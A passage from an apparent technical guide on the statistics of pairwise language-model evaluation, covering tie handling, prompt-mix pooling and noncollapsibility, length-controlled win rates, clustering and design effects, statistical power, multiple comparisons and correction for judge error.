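Giving ties half credit makes A's lead look smaller but no harder to detect. In data set 1, if ties are dropped, the formula requires 198 decisive verdicts, which takes about 253 comparisons because 22% end in ties. With half credit, the formula requires 325 comparisons, but allowing for the smaller spread reduces that to 253 too.

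Counting every tie against one model is worse, because evenly matched models then no longer score 50%. In data set 1, B leads by 2 points if ties count against A, and A leads by 20 points if they count against B.

### What to publish

Evaluators should publish the number of wins, ties and losses for every pair of models. Readers can then treat ties however they prefer, which they can't do with a single percentage. If the data distinguish "both are bad" votes or contradictory verdicts from ordinary ties, evaluators should report the number of each separately.

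The headline can still be one number, as long as it comes with a range. For data set 1, an evaluator could write that A won 96 comparisons, tied 44 and lost 60, for a win rate of 59% with each tie counted as half a win and 61.5% with ties left out. If the judge had to break every tie, A's share would be between 48% (A loses them all) and 70% (A wins them all), and B would need more than 40 of the 44 ties to overtake A. This range is separate from the confidence interval of 53% to 65%, which covers only the chance variation in which prompts were sampled.

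An evaluator building a leaderboard can refit the ranking under several tie rules. *ORAV* (2026), a benchmark for generating video with sound, reports the wins, losses and ties for each pair of systems. It also reports the ranking under all 12 combinations of three tie rules (Davidson, Rao–Kupper and half credit), two treatments of contradictory verdicts (counted as ties or left out) and two selections of test cases. The order of the systems was the same in all 12. The gaps between systems can change even when the order doesn't, so a leaderboard that reports those gaps should also give a range for them.

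## Whether different prompts can be pooled into one number

Even when everyone agrees on how to count ties, a win rate depends on which prompts went into it. Suppose A wins 70% of comparisons on coding prompts and 45% on chat prompts. The pooled win rate is an average of these two, weighted by the mix of prompts:

pooled win rate = coding share × 70% + chat share × 45%

If coding makes up 80% of the prompts, A's win rate is 65%. If coding makes up 10%, A's win rate is 47.5%, so B is ahead, although neither model has changed. The two are tied when coding makes up 20% of the prompts.

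### Who chooses the mix

On Arena, the mix of prompts depends on what visitors choose to type. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* reports that only 0.6% of their prompts are about SQL, the database language, so a database company can learn very little from the overall ranking about how well models handle SQL.

A benchmark's designers choose its mix of prompts, and they may have good reasons not to match anyone's actual use. GDPval's gold subset, for example, gives all 44 occupations the same weight, no matter how many people work in them. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out manual work and tasks that depend on proprietary software or on talking to other people. Within the subset, GPT-5 did better on plain text, while Claude Opus 4.1 did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. A buyer who mostly makes slides and a buyer who mostly writes memos could therefore reasonably prefer different models.

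Win rates can differ greatly between kinds of prompt. *Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) compared two ways of adapting a language model to people's preferences. One was a set of written instructions based on 20 preference judgments, and the other was further training on about 1,000. The written instructions won 83% of comparisons on technical questions from Stack Exchange but only 58% on general requests. The average over seven data sets, weighted equally, was 75%. Someone with general requests should expect a win rate closer to 58%, and the 95% interval for that figure, 48% to 67%, includes an even match.

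The mix of prompts sometimes hardly affects the ranking. *DashArena* refitted its ranking of eight models with every topic weighted equally, and the only change was that two models with overlapping intervals swapped places. Leaving out one topic at a time never moved a model by more than two places. These checks take little extra work because they reuse the same verdicts.

### Why pooling shrinks latent strengths

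Latent strengths are harder to pool than win rates. Suppose model A's log-odds of beating model B are +3 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half. The average is 1.0, which corresponds to a 73% chance of winning and a lead of 174 Elo points. But A wins 95.3% of comparisons on the first half and 26.9% on the second, so its pooled win rate is 61.1%, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.45 and a lead of 78 Elo points.

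This happens because a win probability can't go above 100%. Moving from log-odds of 1 to 3 adds 22 percentage points to A's win rate, whereas moving from 1 to −1 takes away 46. Prompts that are equally far above and below the average therefore don't cancel out, and the shrinkage gets worse as they move further apart:

| Log-odds on the two halves | Average log-odds | Pooled win rate | Log-odds of the pooled win rate |
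|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 1.0 | 73% | 1.00 |
| +2 and 0 | 1.0 | 69% | 0.80 |
| +3 and −1 | 1.0 | 61% | 0.45 |
| +4 and −2 | 1.0 | 55% | 0.20 |

Medical statisticians call this problem *noncollapsibility*. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, notes that it affects ratios of odds but not ratios of probabilities. *Making apples from oranges* has an example that carries over to benchmarks. Suppose A has ten times B's odds of solving every problem, and the problems range from nearly impossible to trivial, with B's log-odds spread evenly between −10 and 10. B solves half of them. A solves only 61.5%, because on most problems both models succeed or both fail. The pooled odds ratio is therefore 1.6, although the ratio on every problem is 10. Adding more problems of the same kind wouldn't close the gap.

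In simulations, *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression* found that the effect grows with both the size of the advantage and the influence of the other variable, here the difficulty of the problem. The effect disappears if either is zero.

The 61% win rate is still an unbiased estimate of how often A beats B on that mix of prompts, and a Bradley–Terry strength of 0.45 converts back to exactly 61%. But it is a mistake to read 0.45 as A's lead on a typical prompt. *Marginal and Conditional Confounding Using Logits* uses *marginal* for an odds ratio that describes the whole population in this way, rather than one that holds a third variable fixed.

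The framework of Frauen and colleagues lets an analyst average either the win probabilities or the strengths over prompts. These are different estimands and can favour different models. Suppose model A's log-odds of beating model B are +5 on 40% of prompts and −2 on the other 60%. A's average strength is 0.8 above B's, but A wins only 47% of comparisons.

Pooling also causes trouble when there are three models, even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right for each kind of prompt. Here half of the prompts are coding and half are chat:

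| Pairing | Log-odds, coding | Log-odds, chat | Pooled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +3 | −1 | 61% |
| B against C | −1 | +3 | 61% |
| A against C | +2 | +2 | 88% |

The first two pooled win rates each have log-odds of 0.45. Adding these predicts that A will beat C 71% of the time, but the true figure is 88%. Some of the misfit in public leaderboards may therefore come from mixing prompts rather than from anything odd about the models or the voters.

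### What a pooled result can hide

Haghtalab and colleagues construct two groups of users who produce identical win rates for every pair of six models. In the first group, 60% of users rank the models from a to f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. In the second group, every user's favourite is a, b or c. If a leaderboard has a, b and c at the top, everybody in the second group will find their favourite there, but 40% of the first group will find the three models they like least. You can't tell the two groups apart from pooled verdicts, however many you collect. The same would be true if the rankings varied by kind of prompt instead of by user.

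Language may be one of the more important divisions in real data. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. The gaps between models were far wider in separate rankings for each language than in the pooled ranking, while separate rankings by task looked much like the pooled one. Grok-4 was among the top five models overall but came last in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

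Some of their evidence is weaker than it sounds. They report that nearly two-thirds of the decisive votes (72% in their introduction) cancel out because another voter chose the opposite model from the same pair. But if A beats B 64% of the time on every kind of prompt, then out of 100 votes, B's 36 cancel 36 of A's. So 72% of the votes cancel without any conflict between kinds of prompt.

Small groups also exaggerate the gaps, and a group needed only 50 votes to get a separate ranking. But random groups of votes showed smaller gaps than language groups, so language probably explains at least part of the difference.

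Moondra and colleagues propose publishing a small set of rankings instead of one. They count a vote as covered if at least one ranking in the set predicts it well. Five rankings cover 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. This measure is generous, because two exactly opposite rankings with large gaps would cover nearly every decisive vote and still be useless. The idea is more helpful if users know beforehand which ranking applies to them, as they would with a ranking for their own language.

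### Stratify, then reweight to a stated mix

The most direct remedy is to *stratify*, which means calculating a separate win rate for each kind of prompt. The analyst then averages these win rates using the shares in a stated target mix:

win rate for the target mix = sum over kinds of (target share × win rate on that kind)

standard error = √(sum over kinds of (target share² × variance / number of prompts))

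Suppose an evaluator has verdicts on 160 coding prompts and 40 chat prompts, with no ties, and A wins 70% of the coding prompts and 45% of the chat prompts, as before. The variance of a single verdict is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for coding and 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475 for chat. For the original mix, A's win rate is 65% with a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. For a buyer whose prompts are 10% coding and 90% chat, A's win rate is 47.5% with a standard error of 7.1 points.

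The uncertainty more than doubles because the answer now depends mostly on 40 chat prompts. If the evaluator had known the buyer's mix in advance and collected 20 coding prompts and 180 chat prompts, the standard error would have been 3.5 points. Choosing the mix before collecting the verdicts is much better than correcting it afterwards.

Reweighting also can't make up for kinds of prompts that are missing from the data. For example, no set of weights will make GDPval informative about manual work, because it contains no manual tasks.

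Ranking models within a narrow category takes many votes. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* estimates that a stable ranking for SQL would need 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes, which means collecting around a million votes overall. It instead trains a language model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to predict every model's strength from the text of a prompt. In predicting held-out votes, the best version's improvement over the pooled leaderboard was several times the pooled leaderboard's improvement over guessing. For example, it predicted that o1-mini would do much better than GPT-4o at arithmetic but much worse at writing a suspenseful horror story.

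*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* builds a leaderboard for a particular user by predicting win rates on each prompt in a sample of that user's prompts, then fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to all the predictions. Because it averages win probabilities and converts them to strengths only at the end, it avoids the problem with averaging log-odds. With 100 to 250 prompts, its leaderboards for mathematics and for Chinese came close to those fitted directly to votes. The models involved are old, and the predictions are only as good as the votes behind them, so a buyer with an unusual kind of prompt should still collect some verdicts directly.

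### Strengths that depend on the prompt

Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, use a simpler model and put more effort into the uncertainty. They describe each prompt by a list of features x, such as whether it involves code. Each AI model i has a general strength and an adjustment for every feature:

strength of i on prompt x = β₀ᵢ + x · βᵢ

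The dot again means multiplying entry by entry and adding the results. For a given x, the difference between two strengths is the log-odds of a win, as in ordinary Bradley–Terry.

They then calculate an interval for the difference between each pair of models, making the intervals wide enough that all the ones they need hold together 95% of the time. One model is clearly better than another if the interval for their difference excludes zero. This gives each model a range of plausible ranks:

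best rank = 1 + number of models that are clearly better

worst rank = number of models − number of models that are clearly worse

Arena's rank spread is similar but compares the models' separate intervals, which can overlap even when two models clearly differ.

Avelar Menendez and colleagues applied this to ten models in a data set of about 140,000 Arena comparisons, leaving out ties. Arena tags each prompt with any of ten categories. These are some of the estimated ranks for prompts with a single tag, with the plausible range in brackets:

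| Model | Code | Creativity | Specificity | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) | 3 (1–7) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) | 1 (1–7) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1–1) | 2 (1–7) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10–10) | 8 (2–10) | 9 (7–10) |

ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 ranked in the top five for all ten tags, and Amazon Nova Pro never ranked below seventh. The ranks of Grok-4 and Qwen-Max depended much more on the prompt. For complex coding prompts, which combine six of the tags, Qwen-Max ranked second (range 1 to 3) and Grok-4 was clearly last. For creative prompts, which combine four tags, Grok-4 was clearly first and Qwen-Max ranked ninth. A single ranking would put both models somewhere in between, which would be wrong for both kinds of prompt.

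Moondra and colleagues used votes from the same data set and found that separating tasks made little difference to how far apart the models were overall. The two findings are compatible because a few models can change places while the total spread stays the same.

Each range in the table has its own 95% guarantee, so with ten models and ten tags we should expect around five of the 100 ranges to miss the true value. The statistical model assumes that the effects of tags add up, so it will miss cases where Grok-4 is unusually good or bad at prompts that are both complex and about code. The analysis also treats the turns of a conversation as independent comparisons, which probably makes the ranges too narrow.

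### Adjusting for length

Besides adjusting for prompts, evaluators adjust for features of the answers, especially length, because judges tend to prefer longer ones. Arena's style control does this for human votes. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known version for AI judges.

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions chosen to represent what people typed into the web demo of an early model called Alpaca. An AI judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline, then a version of GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues showed that the benchmark was easy to manipulate. Against its own standard answers, the baseline model had a win rate of 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

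Their remedy is a logistic regression with three parts:

log-odds of a win = model term + b × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term

The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. Setting the length difference to zero in the fitted regression gives the chance of a win on each of the 805 instructions. The average of these chances estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had the same length.

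Averaging the chances is sensible because it keeps the result on the win-rate scale. Adding a feature like length to a logistic regression can push the models' strengths further apart even when neither model writes longer answers on average, which is another case of noncollapsibility. To see what length control did, an analyst should therefore compare the models' win rates before and after it, rather than their strengths.

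With length control, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Length control also changed some rankings a lot. Before it was applied, Claude 3 Opus had a win rate of 29.0%, and a fine-tuned Mistral model whose answers were nearly twice as long had 33.2%. Afterwards, Claude 3 Opus had 40.4% and the Mistral model had 29.7%.

Dubois and colleagues also tried stratifying by length, averaging the win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate on shorter ones, but this measure was easy to manipulate. They took a set of GPT-4 answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. This raised the stratified win rate by 41 points and the regression's win rate by 8.5 points. The regression's rose less because its fitting procedure limits how much of a model's poor performance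 it can attribute to length.

Researchers still use length control, often as a check on the main result. Krishnan and colleagues fitted a simpler regression, with length as the only feature, and published both versions of every win rate. The comparisons between written instructions and further training moved by at most 4 points, and none changed direction. (They say that no win rate in the paper moved by more than 6 points, but their table has one that rose from 61% to 70%.)

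Like style control, length control can penalise useful information. If A warns about a dangerous drug interaction and B doesn't, A's answer will need an extra sentence, and the correction may remove some of the credit for the warning. Dubois and colleagues call length an "undesirable mediator", meaning that the choice of model affects the verdict through length but shouldn't. That is a judgment about what should count as quality, and it can't be tested with the regression. They acknowledge that comparing answers as if they had the same length is a simplifying assumption.

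The case for length control is mostly practical. The original AlpacaEval didn't control for length, partly because people in the data also preferred longer answers. But developers could climb the leaderboard by making their models wordier. A 41-point swing from one line of instructions is hard to explain as a change in quality. Length control also raised the correlation with Arena's ranking, which is based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. This is only modest support, because the p-value for the improvement was 0.07 and Arena's voters also favor long answers.

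Which win rate to use depends on the question. A company deciding which model to give its users should start with the rate that isn't corrected for length, since users will see the answers at their actual length, provided that the judge favors long answers about as much as users do. A developer who wants to know whether a new version has improved in ways other than writing longer answers should use the corrected rate. If the two rates favor different models, someone should read a sample of the long answers to see what the extra words contain.

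### When one number is enough

One number is enough when a buyer has to choose a single model for everything and the number is based on that buyer's mix of prompts. It is also enough for choosing between two models when one leads on every kind of prompt. A pooled win rate lies between the lowest and highest win rates on the individual kinds of prompt, so changing the mix could change the size of the lead but not reverse it.

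If A leads on some kinds of prompt and B on others, a table of win rates by kind of prompt is more useful than a single number. For the coding and chat example, the table could add that A is better for anyone whose prompts are more than 20% coding. The table is even more useful to a buyer who can choose a model for each prompt, because the best policy is then to use A for coding and B for chat. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* tested this on Arena in January 2025 by sending each prompt to the model it predicted would do best. This scored 25 points higher than the best single model available to it.

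When the data don't support a complete ranking for a given kind of prompt, the right result is a *partial order*, which ranks some pairs of models and leaves the others open. Avelar Menendez and colleagues compared five older models using an earlier set of about 55,000 Arena comparisons, with prompt length as the only feature. For prompts of 14 to 87 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), GPT-4-1106 was first, GPT-4-0613 second and Vicuna-7b last, while GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 could have been in either order. Beyond 1,127 tokens, any of the five could have had any rank. The models may still have differed in quality on long prompts, but these votes couldn't show which was better.

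## How many independent observations a comparison holds

The verdicts in a comparison often provide much less evidence than the same number of independent verdicts would. If a prompt suits model A, A will tend to win on it whoever the judge is, so a second verdict on that prompt partly repeats the first.

Suppose A wins 80% of verdicts on half the prompts and 20% on the other half. Its overall win rate is 50%, but if A wins the first verdict on a prompt, it has a 68% chance of winning the second. The *intra-cluster correlation* measures this dependence as the share of the variance in verdicts that comes from differences between prompts. Here it is 0.09 out of 0.25, or 0.36.

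### The design effect

If each prompt has m verdicts, the variance of the win rate is larger than it would be with independent verdicts by a factor that survey statisticians call the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation

Dividing the number of verdicts by the design effect gives the number of independent verdicts they are worth.

GDPval has 1,980 verdicts per model, nine on each of 220 tasks. If verdicts on the same task have a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.4 = 4.2, and the 1,980 verdicts give about as much information as 471 independent ones. For Claude Opus 4.1's score of 47.6%, the 95% interval is then plus or minus 4.5 points, compared with 2.2 points if the verdicts are treated as independent.

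The correlation of 0.4 is an assumption, but the 71% agreement that Patwardhan and colleagues found between expert graders makes it plausible. If we ignore ties and the sides are evenly matched, two graders whose verdicts are unrelated would agree about half the time, so 71% agreement implies a correlation of about 0.4. Verdicts on different attempts at the same task are probably less correlated. If their correlation is 0.2, the design effect is 3.0 and the verdicts hold as much information as 660 independent ones.

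Adding verdicts on the same tasks soon stops helping. This is what happens with 220 tasks and a correlation of 0.4:

| Verdicts per task | Total verdicts | Worth | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 220 | ± 6.6 points |
| 3 | 660 | 367 | ± 5.1 points |
| 9 | 1,980 | 471 | ± 4.5 points |
| 27 | 5,940 | 521 | ± 4.3 points |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 550 | ± 4.2 points |

One verdict on each of 1,980 different tasks would give plus or minus 2.2 points.

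Prompts can also be related to each other, as when a reading test asks several questions about one passage or a multilingual test translates one question into many languages. When Miller allowed for such groups in results from Anthropic models, the standard error became 1.9 times as large on MGSM, a set of translated mathematics problems, and 3 times as large on DROP, a reading test. DROP's questions therefore gave only about as precise an estimate as one-ninth as many independent questions would.

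### Cluster-robust standard errors

An analyst doesn't need to know the correlation in advance, because a *cluster-robust* standard error takes it from the data:

1. Give each verdict a score of 1, ½ or 0, and subtract the overall win rate.
2. Add up the results within each prompt.
3. Square each prompt's total and add the squares together.
4. Take the square root and divide by the total number of verdicts.

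Suppose there are four prompts with three verdicts each, and A wins 3, 2, 1 and 0 of them. The win rate is 50%, or an average of 1.5 wins per prompt, and the prompts differ from that average by 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The squares of these differences add up to 5, so the standard error is √5 / 12, or 18.6 percentage points. Treating the verdicts as independent would give 14.4 points. If A had instead won 3, 3, 0 and 0, the standard error would be 25 points, the same as for four independent verdicts.

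Adding before squaring is what makes the method work. When verdicts on a prompt agree, their deviations build up instead of cancelling.

If every prompt has the same number of verdicts, an easier way to get the same answer is to average the verdicts on each prompt and treat those averages as the observations. For average scores, the difference between the models' scores replaces the verdict.

Four prompts are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but far too few for a real interval, because the method underestimates uncertainty when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters and says that with 11 to 20, a test at the 5% level gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using any interval based on the central limit theorem, including clustered ones, with fewer than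 a few hundred data points.

### Resampling whole prompts

The bootstrap handles clusters too, provided that it resamples prompts rather than verdicts. For GDPval, the steps would be:

1. Draw 220 tasks at random from the 220, putting each one back after drawing it. Some tasks will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all nine verdicts for each task drawn.
3. Calculate the win rate.
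4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average. It is more useful for estimates without a simple formula, since step 3 can just as well fit a Bradley–Terry model or calculate a Hodges–Lehmann estimate.

Drawing individual verdicts in step 1 would give the interval of 2.2 points, which is too narrow. Keeping the 220 tasks fixed and redrawing only the grades for each piece of work, as Patwardhan and colleagues did for their figures on agreement between graders, would show how the result might change with other graders on the same tasks. That interval would be wrong for a claim about professional work in general.

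### When the same judges see many prompts

Judges also create clusters. A judge who likes long answers will favour the wordier model on every prompt, so grouping by prompt alone misses part of the dependence.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of treating ratings from the same person as independent. Using a data set of 350 conversations that the same 123 people rated for safety, they simulated two models, one slightly worse than the other, and tested whether 5,000 ratings could detect the difference. When they resampled raters separately for each conversation, as if each rating came from a new person, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019. When they resampled whole raters along with conversations, it was 0.045. In a second data set, where the same people rated batches of 20 comments,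 accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

A panel of AI judges has a similar problem, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the design-effect formula their nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. On a test of pairwise preferences, the correlation was 0.44 and the equivalent was 2.0. As a panel grows, this number approaches one divided by the correlation, so with a correlation of 0.39 it could not exceed 2.6 however many judges were added.

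Results for other panels are similar. *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks product labels, estimates that its 21 judge configurations are worth about 2.6 independent votes. *RoPoLL* (2026) found correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between its judges' scores, which puts the limit between 1.4 and 2.0 independent votes.

### More prompts or more verdicts?

For estimating a win rate, new prompts are usually the better purchase. The exception is when prompts are expensive. If c is the cost of a new prompt divided by the cost of one more verdict, the best number of verdicts per prompt is:

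m = √(c × (1 − correlation) / correlation)

With a correlation of 0.4 and prompts that cost six times as much as verdicts, m is 3. Nine verdicts would be the best choice only if a prompt cost 54 times as much as a verdict. (GDPval's extra verdicts had another use, since they showed how often experts agree.)

Published advice seems to conflict on whether to label more items or collect more ratings per item. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, with a large budget, labelling more items can be better than relabelling the same ones, under certain assumptions about binary comparisons. Pandita and colleagues suggest more raters per item, but many of their metrics measure how closely a model matches the whole spread of human opinion on each item, which one or two ratings can't show.

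### How many verdicts a comparison needs

*Power* is the chance that a study will detect a difference of a given size. For a win rate, detection usually means that the observed rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. To get there 90% of the time, the true rate has to be another 1.28 standard errors further out. The standard error is about 0.5 / √n, so:

margin = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5 / √n

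Solving for n gives Lee's formula, which came up in the discussion of ties:

n = 2.63 / margin²

| True win rate | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 26,300 |
| 52% | 6,575 |
| 55% | 1,052 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 70% | 66 |

Halving the margin to be detected quadruples the number of verdicts needed. This applies to independent verdicts that pick a winner, so clustering raises the number further. With nine verdicts per prompt and a correlation of 0.4 between verdicts on the same prompt, detecting a 56% win rate would take about 3,070 verdicts on about 340 prompts.

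The formula for average scores is similar. For 80% power, which is the more common target, Miller's version is:

n = 7.85 × variance of the differences / lead²

Data set 2 has six prompts. The variance was 15.2, so detecting a 3-point lead would take about 14 prompts, or slightly more because the formula underestimates the number needed when samples are small.

A pilot of 30 to 100 verdicts, which Lee suggests for estimating the margin, is an unreliable basis for deciding how many verdicts to collect. If A wins 56% of 50 verdicts, the 95% interval for its win rate runs from 42% to 70%, so the comparison might need 66 verdicts or many thousands. It is safer to choose the smallest lead worth detecting and plan for that.

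Close pairs are fairly common. In six of Lee's 34 Arena pairs (17.6%), the win rate was within 10 points of even. The median margin among these six was 7.2 points, which takes about 500 votes to detect. With only 34 pairs, the true share could easily be 10% or 30%. Clustering by prompt made no difference there, because hardly any prompt appeared twice for the same pair. (Lee's check doesn't cover people who vote many times.)

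Lee also asks whether an evaluator would need fewer verdicts after judging a few prompts of each type, finding the types where the models differ most, and collecting the remaining verdicts on those. Lee proves that when the differences are spread over many types of prompt, no strategy does much better in the worst case than sampling each type in proportion to its share. In replays of real data, targeting verdicts didn't help on Arena on average, and across 15 pairs on MT-Bench it raised the average chance of detection only from 6.7% to 8.1%.

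Even where it works, this kind of allocation is better for detecting a difference than for measuring its size. An evaluator who concentrates on the prompts where A and B differ most has to reweight the verdicts before reporting a win rate for the original mix of prompts.

Lee's claim that curated benchmarks make differences easier to detect is less convincing. Win rates varied less between prompts on MT-Bench than on Arena, but in Lee's table the margins on MT-Bench are also smaller, both at the median (28.5 points against 32.1) and at the 10th percentile (4.7 against 8.2).

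### Unresolved gaps on two leaderboards

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied the same kind of calculation to published rankings. For each pair of models, Kotawala calculated how many questions a benchmark would need for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one observed, and called the pair "unresolved" if the benchmark had fewer.

The first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard tested openly available models. In 40 comparisons between five small models on four of its tests, 11 were unresolved. These included all seven gaps of 2 percentage points or less and four of the ten between 2 and 5 points. Every gap above 5 points was resolved. On MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten were unresolved.

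These comparisons measure accuracy, where every answer is right or wrong, so the counts don't apply to preference verdicts. A gap also has to reach 2.8 standard errors to count as resolved, while 1.96 is enough for statistical significance. One gap of 0.46 points was therefore unresolved even though its p-value was 0.049.

The number of unresolved model pairs on MMLU-Pro rose from four to six when Kotawala treated the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters. The models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart, a difference that 432 independent questions would have been enough to resolve. The correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but the design effect grows with cluster size. With about 859 questions per subject, it was 31.5, which raised the number of questions needed to 13,621.

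Six is the right count if the 14 subjects represent a wider range of subjects that the benchmark could have included, but not for someone who only cares about these 14. Fourteen is also a small number of clusters, although the count stayed at five or six in 99.9% of Kotawala's bootstrap samples.

### Many comparisons and early stopping

Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about two "significant" differences on average, and a developer could publicize only those.

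The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next smallest with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies either Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg to every pair, so the user can't correct for only the comparisons that look interesting. In Kotawala's analysis, a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons roughly doubled the number of questions needed and raised the number of unresolved pairs from 11 to 14.

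Stopping when the result looks good causes the same problem even with a single pair of models. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, and an evaluator tests for a difference after every 100 verdicts, stopping at 1,000 verdicts or as soon as p falls below 0.05. The chance of declaring a winner is then about 19% instead of 5%, because the evaluator runs up to ten tests and each can give a false positive.

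An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the number of verdicts beforehand, but a public leaderboard can't, because votes keep arriving and people look at it every day. *Anytime-valid* tests are designed for this situation. One kind keeps a running measure of the evidence that starts at 1 and, if the models are equal, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can check it as often as they like and stop when it reaches 20. This requires a larger sample, about 2.15 times as large on MMLU-Pro by Kotawala's calculation.

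### Why small studies exaggerate

Suppose A's true win rate is 55% and an evaluator collects 100 independent verdicts. The standard error is 5 points, so the result is significant only if A wins at least 60. Every significant result in A's favour therefore shows a margin at least twice the true one.

The study has about a 17% chance of a significant result. When A is significantly ahead, its observed win rate averages about 62%, which corresponds to an Elo lead of nearly 90 points instead of the true 35. With 1,052 verdicts, the average win rate in significant results is 55.3%, only slightly above the true rate.

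Small studies can also favour the wrong model. If A's true win rate is 51%, more than a quarter of the significant results from studies with 100 verdicts will favour B.

Selecting the significant estimates introduces bias, even though the full set is unbiased. This happens whether a developer announces only successful comparisons or a reader remembers only those. Stopping early has the same effect, because a study tends to stop when luck has pushed the estimate up. Fresh verdicts will usually shrink the lead, as they do for the best of several private variants on Arena.

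### "Not detected" is different from "equal"

If A wins 52 of 100 verdicts, the difference is not significant. The 95% interval for A's win rate runs from 42% to 62%, so the models may be equal, or A may be well ahead or well behind. Lee notes that a study with fewer than 500 verdicts will often miss the lead of a model whose true win rate is 56%, because of the small number of verdicts rather than the models. Kotawala warns against treating an unresolved pair as tied.

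To show that two models are nearly equal, an evaluator needs an interval that is narrow as well as close to 50%. If a difference of up to 2 points in either direction is acceptable, that takes at least 2,400 independent verdicts, even if the observed win rate is exactly 50%. A non-inferiority test needs fewer verdicts, because it only has to rule out that the new model is worse by more than a margin fixed in advance.

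## What judge error does to the estimated size

A confidence interval around a win rate accounts for the random choice of prompts, but not for judges picking the worse answer. Random mistakes make a lead look smaller than it is, while mistakes that favour one model can raise or lower the estimate.

### Random error pulls the win rate towards 50%

Suppose that every pair of answers has a correct verdict, with no ties, and that the judge gets it wrong with probability e, whichever model is better. If A's true win rate is t, A wins a verdict either by being better when the judge is right or by being worse when the judge is wrong:

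observed win rate = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e = e + (1 − 2e)t

If the true win rate is 70% and the judge's error rate e is 20%, the observed win rate is 62%. A's margin over 50% shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12, and its Elo lead shrinks from 147 points to 85. A 90% chance of detecting A's lead takes 66 verdicts at a win rate of 70%, but 183 at 62%.

This kind of error can't change which model is ahead if e is below one half and is the same whichever model is better. But judges usually find large differences easier to see than small ones, so e can differ between the two cases. Suppose A is slightly better on 60% of prompts, where the judge errs 40% of the time, and B is much better on the other 40%, where the judge errs 5% of the time. A's observed win rate is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 38%, so B appears to be ahead even though the judge has no preference for either model.

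### Inverting the formula

An analyst who knows e can undo the shrinkage:

true win rate = (observed win rate − e) / (1 − 2e)

In the example, (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.6 gives back 70%. Dividing by 0.6 also makes the standard error 1.67 times as large, so with 200 verdicts it rises from 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points.

Usually the analyst has to estimate e as well, which widens the interval further:

variance of the corrected win rate = (variance of the observed win rate + (2t − 1)² × variance of e) / (1 − 2e)²

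If the estimate of e comes from 100 pairs whose correct verdicts are known, its standard error is 4 points. The 95% interval is then 58% to 82% for the corrected win rate, compared with 55% to 69% for the uncorrected rate. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, uncertainty about e would leave an interval of plus or minus 5 points around the corrected rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, allow the judge to have two error rates. *Sensitivity* is the chance that the judge picks A when A is better, and *specificity* is the chance that it picks B when B is better:

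observed win rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

true win rate = (observed win rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

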